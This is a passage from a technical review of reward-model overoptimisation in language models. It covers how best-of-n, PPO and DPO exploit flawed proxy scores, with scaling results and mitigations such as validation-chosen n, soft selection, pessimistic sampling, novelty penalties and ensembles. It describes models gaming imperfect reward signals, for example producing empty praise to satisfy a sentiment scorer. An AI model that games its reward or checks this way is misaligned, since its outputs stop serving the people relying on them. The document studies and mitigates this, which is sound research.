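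They also found that different mistakes matter for the two methods. The accuracy that best predicted best-of-n came from comparing middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, it came from comparing very good answers with middling ones, presumably because PPO moved the model further up the ranking. (The 90 pairs involve only ten models, so they contain less independent evidence than the number suggests. Randomly flipped labels are also a gentler kind of flaw than a consistent bias.)

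In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a case where best-of-n and RL gave different results. They built a test for reward models and compared 113 models' scores on it with their best-of-16 results on tasks including mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models for PPO.

The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse PPO results, but above a modest level, higher scores made little difference. Reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the trained model, and these had been built from a different starting model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty, but the problem remained, though the same reward models were still good at selecting answers.

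This could matter for cheap metrics, because a sentiment classifier almost never comes from the same model as the text it scores. If the effect is general, such classifiers would be safer for selection than for training. But Malik and colleagues only tested reward models with the same tokenizer as the trained model, and nobody has shown that small classifiers show the same effect. They also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their results don't show how far the target falls after its peak.

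### How much gain the preference data can support

None of these studies gives a rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of training data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If the proxy is trained on M comparisons and the policy can move K nats from the base model, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The K part is the σ√(2·KL) ceiling again. The M part comes from a similar argument in a simplified world where every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons involve at most 2M. The data contain no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gives only an average reward. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then the most one can do is pick the best of about 2pM. Together, the two limits are

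$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and pM are large.

The practical advice is to let the divergence K grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, whose divergence is about ln n − 1, this means letting n grow in proportion to M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples. The gain is small, though, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

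The theory explains why the gain levels off better than it explains why it falls. The theory's proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so on average its score equals the gold score under any policy that uses the same data. Optimising such a proxy too hard can waste effort, but it can't lower the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be a wrong estimate of the gold reward given the data, as real reward models evidently are.

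The experiment was in some respects much larger than the 2022 one. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Each of 1,000 training prompts supplied 300 comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They had the base model write 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They then found the n that gave the highest average gold score for each proxy, and fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks for several choices of f.

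The table gives R² for seven of the ten settings. About a third of the "noisy" labels favoured the response with the lower gold score. "Tilt" is the exponential tilt.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilt | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilt | 0.947 | 0.949 |
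| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilt | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The data rule out much faster growth. For the first row, √M had an R² of 0.803 and M itself 0.571. But log M fits almost as well as √log M, and slightly better in two rows. This is expected, because the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when drawn through the same endpoints, at M = 600 and M = 300,000. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies with exact labels, but they did not distinguish the two for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. The safest conclusion is that the peak gold score rises very slowly with the amount of data.

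Other features of the design also limit what the fits can show. The constant a is free, so the fits test the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain. The number of prompts always rose with the number of comparisons (two prompts at M = 600), so prompt variety may account for some of the improvement. The analysis uses only the peaks, so it tests the dependence on M but not the switch between the M limit and the K limit.

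The tilt also stands in for RL without training a policy. Its close agreement with best-of-n therefore shows only that two ways of reweighting the same pool of base-model responses give similar peaks. Aouad and colleagues list tests with real policy training and with human preferences as future work.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate proxy score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods, although IPO was less prone to this.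 Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to decline almost immediately.

The 2022 formula for RL fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The two formulas may therefore differ more because of the particular PPO runs of 2022 than because selection and training differ in general.

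In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train models to write stories. In this method, a judge model repeatedly compares two new stories from the model as it trains. The judges learned from the labels of a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Some gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. The study didn't test best-of-n, so it doesn't show whether the same judges would be better at selection.

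The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but training against judges that answered immediately led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test with one reasoning judge, training against a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training against a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

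Stopping at the right time mattered a great deal. With a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, the writer never peaked as high but was rated 542 at step 460. Larger writers also peaked sooner under the trained reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding about model size, because that finding concerned KL divergence, not training steps.

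In one of the comparisons that the immediate judge won, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, so even the best gold ratings did not rule out obvious repetition. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model compare the best outputs from the two kinds of judge. It chose those from the immediate judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold evaluator's ranking.

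## Ways to limit exploitation at inference time

The simplest way to protect the target under best-of-n is to measure it at several values of n and use the n with the highest average target score. This requires prompts, a pool of base-model samples and some target labels. More elaborate methods change the selection rule or the score, but most still need target labels to set their strength.

### Choosing n on labelled samples

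Suppose one draws 64 outputs for each of 200 prompts and scores them with the cheap metric. If the outputs also have target labels, the subset-averaging estimator gives the average target at every n up to 64. Labelling all 12,800 outputs would be expensive, but most of them hardly affect the result. At n = 16, each prompt's 20 highest-scoring outputs carry 99.9% of the weight. At n = 4 they carry 79%, so one should also label a random sample of the rest.

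The same labels give the whole curve, which may turn more than once, so there's no reason to stop at the first decline. The highest estimate on the curve also tends to be too high, because picking a maximum favours lucky values. *Whether or Where?* therefore chose a cap on n using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The data covered 65 task and reward-model pairs, with 32 answers to each prompt.

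Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from six combinations, all on Python programming tasks, where the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average. The cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in those six. One reward model did best at n = 2, and for three others any selection lowered accuracy. The remaining combinations showed little need for a cap, though these results don't cover n above 32.

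Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, describe a related bias that arises when a judge's scores vary between runs. The scores used to pick a winner overstate its quality, but scoring the winner again gives an unbiased estimate.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, need only one labelled text per prompt, plus a pool of unlabelled samples. Their estimator averages a model's predictions of the target over the best-of-n winners in the pool, then corrects this average using the labelled texts. Each correction is the label minus the prediction, multiplied by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the labelled text's rank (assuming no ties or repeated texts). The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

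The estimate is less precise at large n because most labelled texts get almost no weight. If the predictions don't help, a thousand labels on random texts give about as much precision as 234 labels on actual winners at n = 8, but only about 8 at n = 256. In one of Schweisthal and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval was 0.052 wide at n = 8 and 0.455 at n = 256.

Safe Improvement is a proposed rule for choosing n cautiously. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the base model at each n and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it returns to n = 1. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small reward model called OASST, always using n = 256 often lowered accuracy when the base model was already strong (Qwen3.5-4B). Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimated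 improvement.

Validation works well with cheap metrics, such as a sentiment classifier, a word-overlap score or a length count, because it only needs the metric to rank samples. If the metric misjudges even ordinary samples, validation will select n = 1. But validation only finds the best n for a given metric, and with a bad metric even that n may improve quality very little.

### Choosing among the candidates at random

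Soft best-of-n draws n candidates, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table shows how often soft best-of-n would return each of four candidate reviews.

| Candidate | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 20 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.10 | 25% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
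| Mixed review | 0.60 | 25% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Specific praise | 0.90 | 25% | 36.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Empty praise | 0.99 | 25% | 51.6% | 85.8% | 100% |

A λ of about 4 works best for getting specific praise. It removes most of the complaints while giving little weight to the small gap in score between specific praise (0.90) and empty praise (0.99). It still returns empty praise more often than specific praise, as any rule that favours higher scores will.

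Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the soft version depends on the scale of the score. If it used log odds instead of probabilities, it would return the empty praise more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 4. Using each text's rank as the score avoids this problem.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a limit on how far the method can move from the base model. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most

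$$\ln \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

which never exceeds λ. With λ = 2, the output therefore stays within 2 nats of the base model even at n = 1,000, where ordinary best-of-n reaches 5.91. One can then set n by the available compute and λ by the amount of selection pressure the metric can bear.

Aminian and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with a language model judging harmlessness. When a weak reward model selected the answers, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and the soft version reduced the decline. But harmlessness stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 throughout that experiment, so there was little improvement to lose. *Whether or Where?* also compared a rank-based soft version with the cap on n. The soft version gained 0.68 points over best-of-32 and the cap gained 0.85, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error.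 The cap also needs fewer samples.

Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. At μ = 3 it uses four samples on average, and 5% of the time it uses only one. Its win rate against a fresh base-model sample is 77%, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

Best-of-Poisson's distribution almost matches the exponential tilt in the ranks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* found that, at the same average rank, the method's KL divergence exceeded the optimum by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to that optimum, so the improvement is small. Best-of-Poisson allows finer adjustment because μ can take any positive value, but it always returns the top-scoring candidate and will exploit a flawed metric if μ is too large.

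### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from the same paper, is a three-step method for finding the best n, λ or μ using texts that have both a proxy score and a target score.

1. Replace each proxy score with its rank among the sampled texts, from 0 to 1.
2. Write the average target as a function of the setting, and estimate its slope from the labelled texts.
3. Find the setting where the slope is zero, rounding to a whole number in the case of n.

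For soft best-of-n, the slope of the average target score with respect to selection pressure is zero when the target score and the proxy rank are uncorrelated among the texts the method returns. If the correlation is positive, a little more pressure would still help, and if it is negative, the pressure is already too high.

The paper's synthetic test used 60,000 summaries of one post and set the proxy equal to the target, except among the highest-scoring texts, where higher proxy scores meant lower target scores. When that reversal covered the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved a 10% higher average target score than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. A more realistic test used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the target score rose and then fell, HedgeTune found settings near the peak. Where the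 proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which is ordinary sampling.

HedgeTune needs a target score for every text it uses, but the texts only have to be scored once for a given set-up. The paper suggests getting the scores from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. That would often be practical for a sentiment task, since a few thousand judge calls cost little, but the judge's flaws would affect the tuned setting. Solving for a zero slope also relies on the theorem that the target has at most one turning point. That theorem is false as stated, so it is safer to plot the whole curve from the same scores.

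### Selecting more cautiously

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a proxy that is accurate on average can still fail at large n. They measure the proxy's error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and target on base-model samples. Best-of-n makes any text at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the average squared error among its winners can be as large as n·ε², and the average error as large as √(n·ε²).

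Suppose both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is correct except on 0.25% of texts, which it scores 1 when their true score is 0. Then ε² is only 0.0025. If no other text scores as high as 1, best-of-16 returns one of the bad texts about 4% of the time, and best-of-400 does so about 63% of the time.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each text's base probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s - c}{\beta}\right)$$

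where s is the score, β sets the amount of caution and c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the exponential tilt's grows much faster. The program estimates c from n samples. It then goes through samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. More samples make this procedure more accurate but don't increase the selection pressure, which depends on β.

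The earlier example shows the difference. Half of the base model's reviews are complaints (score 0), a quarter are specific praise (0.90) and a quarter are empty praise (0.99).

| Rule, with its best setting | Share of specific praise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 25% |
| Best-of-n, n = 2 | 31% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 3, many candidates | 41% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.47 | 48% |

At β = 0.47 the cut-off is 0, so the rule accepts each review with a probability equal to its score. It rejects all the complaints and treats both kinds of praise almost alike. No rule based on this score alone can do better than 50% unless it favors lower scores over higher ones. When β is about 0.02 or below, however, the rule returns only empty praise.

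Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on coverage, or how readily the base model writes good texts. If the ideal output is the base model restricted to its best 1% of texts, the coverage coefficient C is 100. With a suitable β, their rule falls short of that ideal by at most a constant times √(C·ε²), and no method can do better in general. With a suitable n, best-of-n is guaranteed only to keep the shortfall to about the cube root of C·ε², which is larger when C·ε² is small.

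For a cheap metric, the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything. In the praise example, C is 4 and ε² is about 0.25, because the classifier is badly wrong about a quarter of the texts. This makes the bound about 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without the constant. The rule still helped in that example, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

The experiments used n = 8,192 and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini.

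| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new rule helps most clearly with the weakest reward model, and most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but didn't choose the best n for best-of-n sampling. With a well-chosen n, the new rule's advantage would be smaller.

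### Penalising unfamiliar texts

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that Huang and colleagues' rule holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. Their method lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden-layer values on a set of ordinary base-model answers. Its predictions should be accurate only for familiar text, so they subtract λ times the squared prediction error from each answer's score. Best-of-n then runs as usual on the adjusted scores.

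The predictor was trained on GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested on three sets of problems, including MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which has mixed reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
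| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At n = 512, adding the penalty helps on all three tests. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the unmodified reward model with a well-chosen n would have done better than the penalized one at n = 512. Using the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best on those two tests, which suggests that the reward model was contributing mostly errors.

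The penalty may also work partly by favouring the expected format. In one example from the paper, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was wrong, long and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Accuracy also depends on what the network predicts. The best accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own hidden values and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. A more accurate predictor wasn't better, because it also learned to predict unfamiliar text.

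One could build the same penalty for a sentiment classifier, which has hidden layers, but not for a length count or a word-overlap score, which have none. The larger problem is that many of these metrics' flaws involve text the base model often produces. If a quarter of the base model's reviews are empty praise, the predictor will learn empty praise very well, and the penalty will have little effect on it. The method should be more useful against strange strings that appear only at large n.

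### Several scorers instead of one

A fixed classifier gives no direct estimate of its uncertainty. It can give a text a score of 0.99 for "positive" even if the text is unlike anything in its training data. Disagreement between several scorers is a rough substitute for an uncertainty estimate.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models score one text 0.40 and the fifth scores it 0.99, while all five score another text 0.50. The first text ranks higher by the average (0.52 against 0.50), but the second ranks higher by the lowest score (0.50 against 0.40) and by the average minus half the variance (0.50 against 0.49).

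In one experiment, best-of-n used up to 12,500 samples, and a larger reward model measured the target. With accurate training labels, all three ways of combining reward models ended about 30% higher on the target than a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%, but averaging still led to overoptimisation, while the other two methods did not.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the better ensembles rewarded some bad outputs because all their members made similar errors. A larger model used as the target wouldn't reveal those errors if it shared them, which may be one reason the two papers reached different conclusions.

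In the earlier example of a score made up of true quality, a shared error and a separate error, all with variance 1, best-of-16 with one scorer raises true quality by 1.02. Averaging five scorers reduces the variance of the separate errors to 0.2 and increases the gain to 1.19. With unlimited scorers, the gain is 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect score, because averaging does not reduce the shared error.

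Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles use fewer computing resources or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including one in which the members share a network and differ only in the last layer. It reports a comparison in which members with small trained changes throughout the network resisted exploitation better.

Ensembles of small classifiers are practical because running five of them takes little compute compared with generating the texts. But five sentiment classifiers trained on similar reviews will probably all give empty praise high scores. A different kind of check would add more, such as a classifier for whether a review mentions anything specific about the film. Requiring a text to score well on both could exceed the 50% limit in the praise example. Adjusting the sentiment score alone can't do this unless the adjustment favors lower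 scores.

### What carries over to guided decoding

Validation can also be used to choose the guidance strength in guided decoding, just as it is used to choose n in best-of-n sampling. Each strength needs its own generations, but these are already samples from the method being tested, so a pool of candidates doesn't need to be labelled. With 200 labelled texts per strength, the estimated share of texts that meet a pass/fail target has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Testing five strengths would take 1,000 labels.

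A program can also limit the KL divergence by adding it up at each step and returning to the base model's probabilities before the total passes a chosen limit, such as 3 nats. This limits the average divergence, but not how much more likely any particular text can become. To limit that as well, the program can track how much more likely the text so far is than under the base model, and stop steering before any next token could take the ratio above 64, which is also the maximum for best-of-64. Neither limit protects against flaws that are already common in the base model's output, such as empty praise.

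Soft best-of-n can replace the hard choice in blockwise decoding, where the program selects one short continuation at a time. The limit of λ nats then applies to each block, so λ = 0.5 over 16 blocks allows up to 8 nats in total. Ensembles can score fragments as well as finished texts. Taking the lowest score at each step would stop a single faulty scorer from promoting a token. The penalty for unfamiliar text would need a predictor trained on fragments, since one trained only on finished reviews might flag every opening as unfamiliar.
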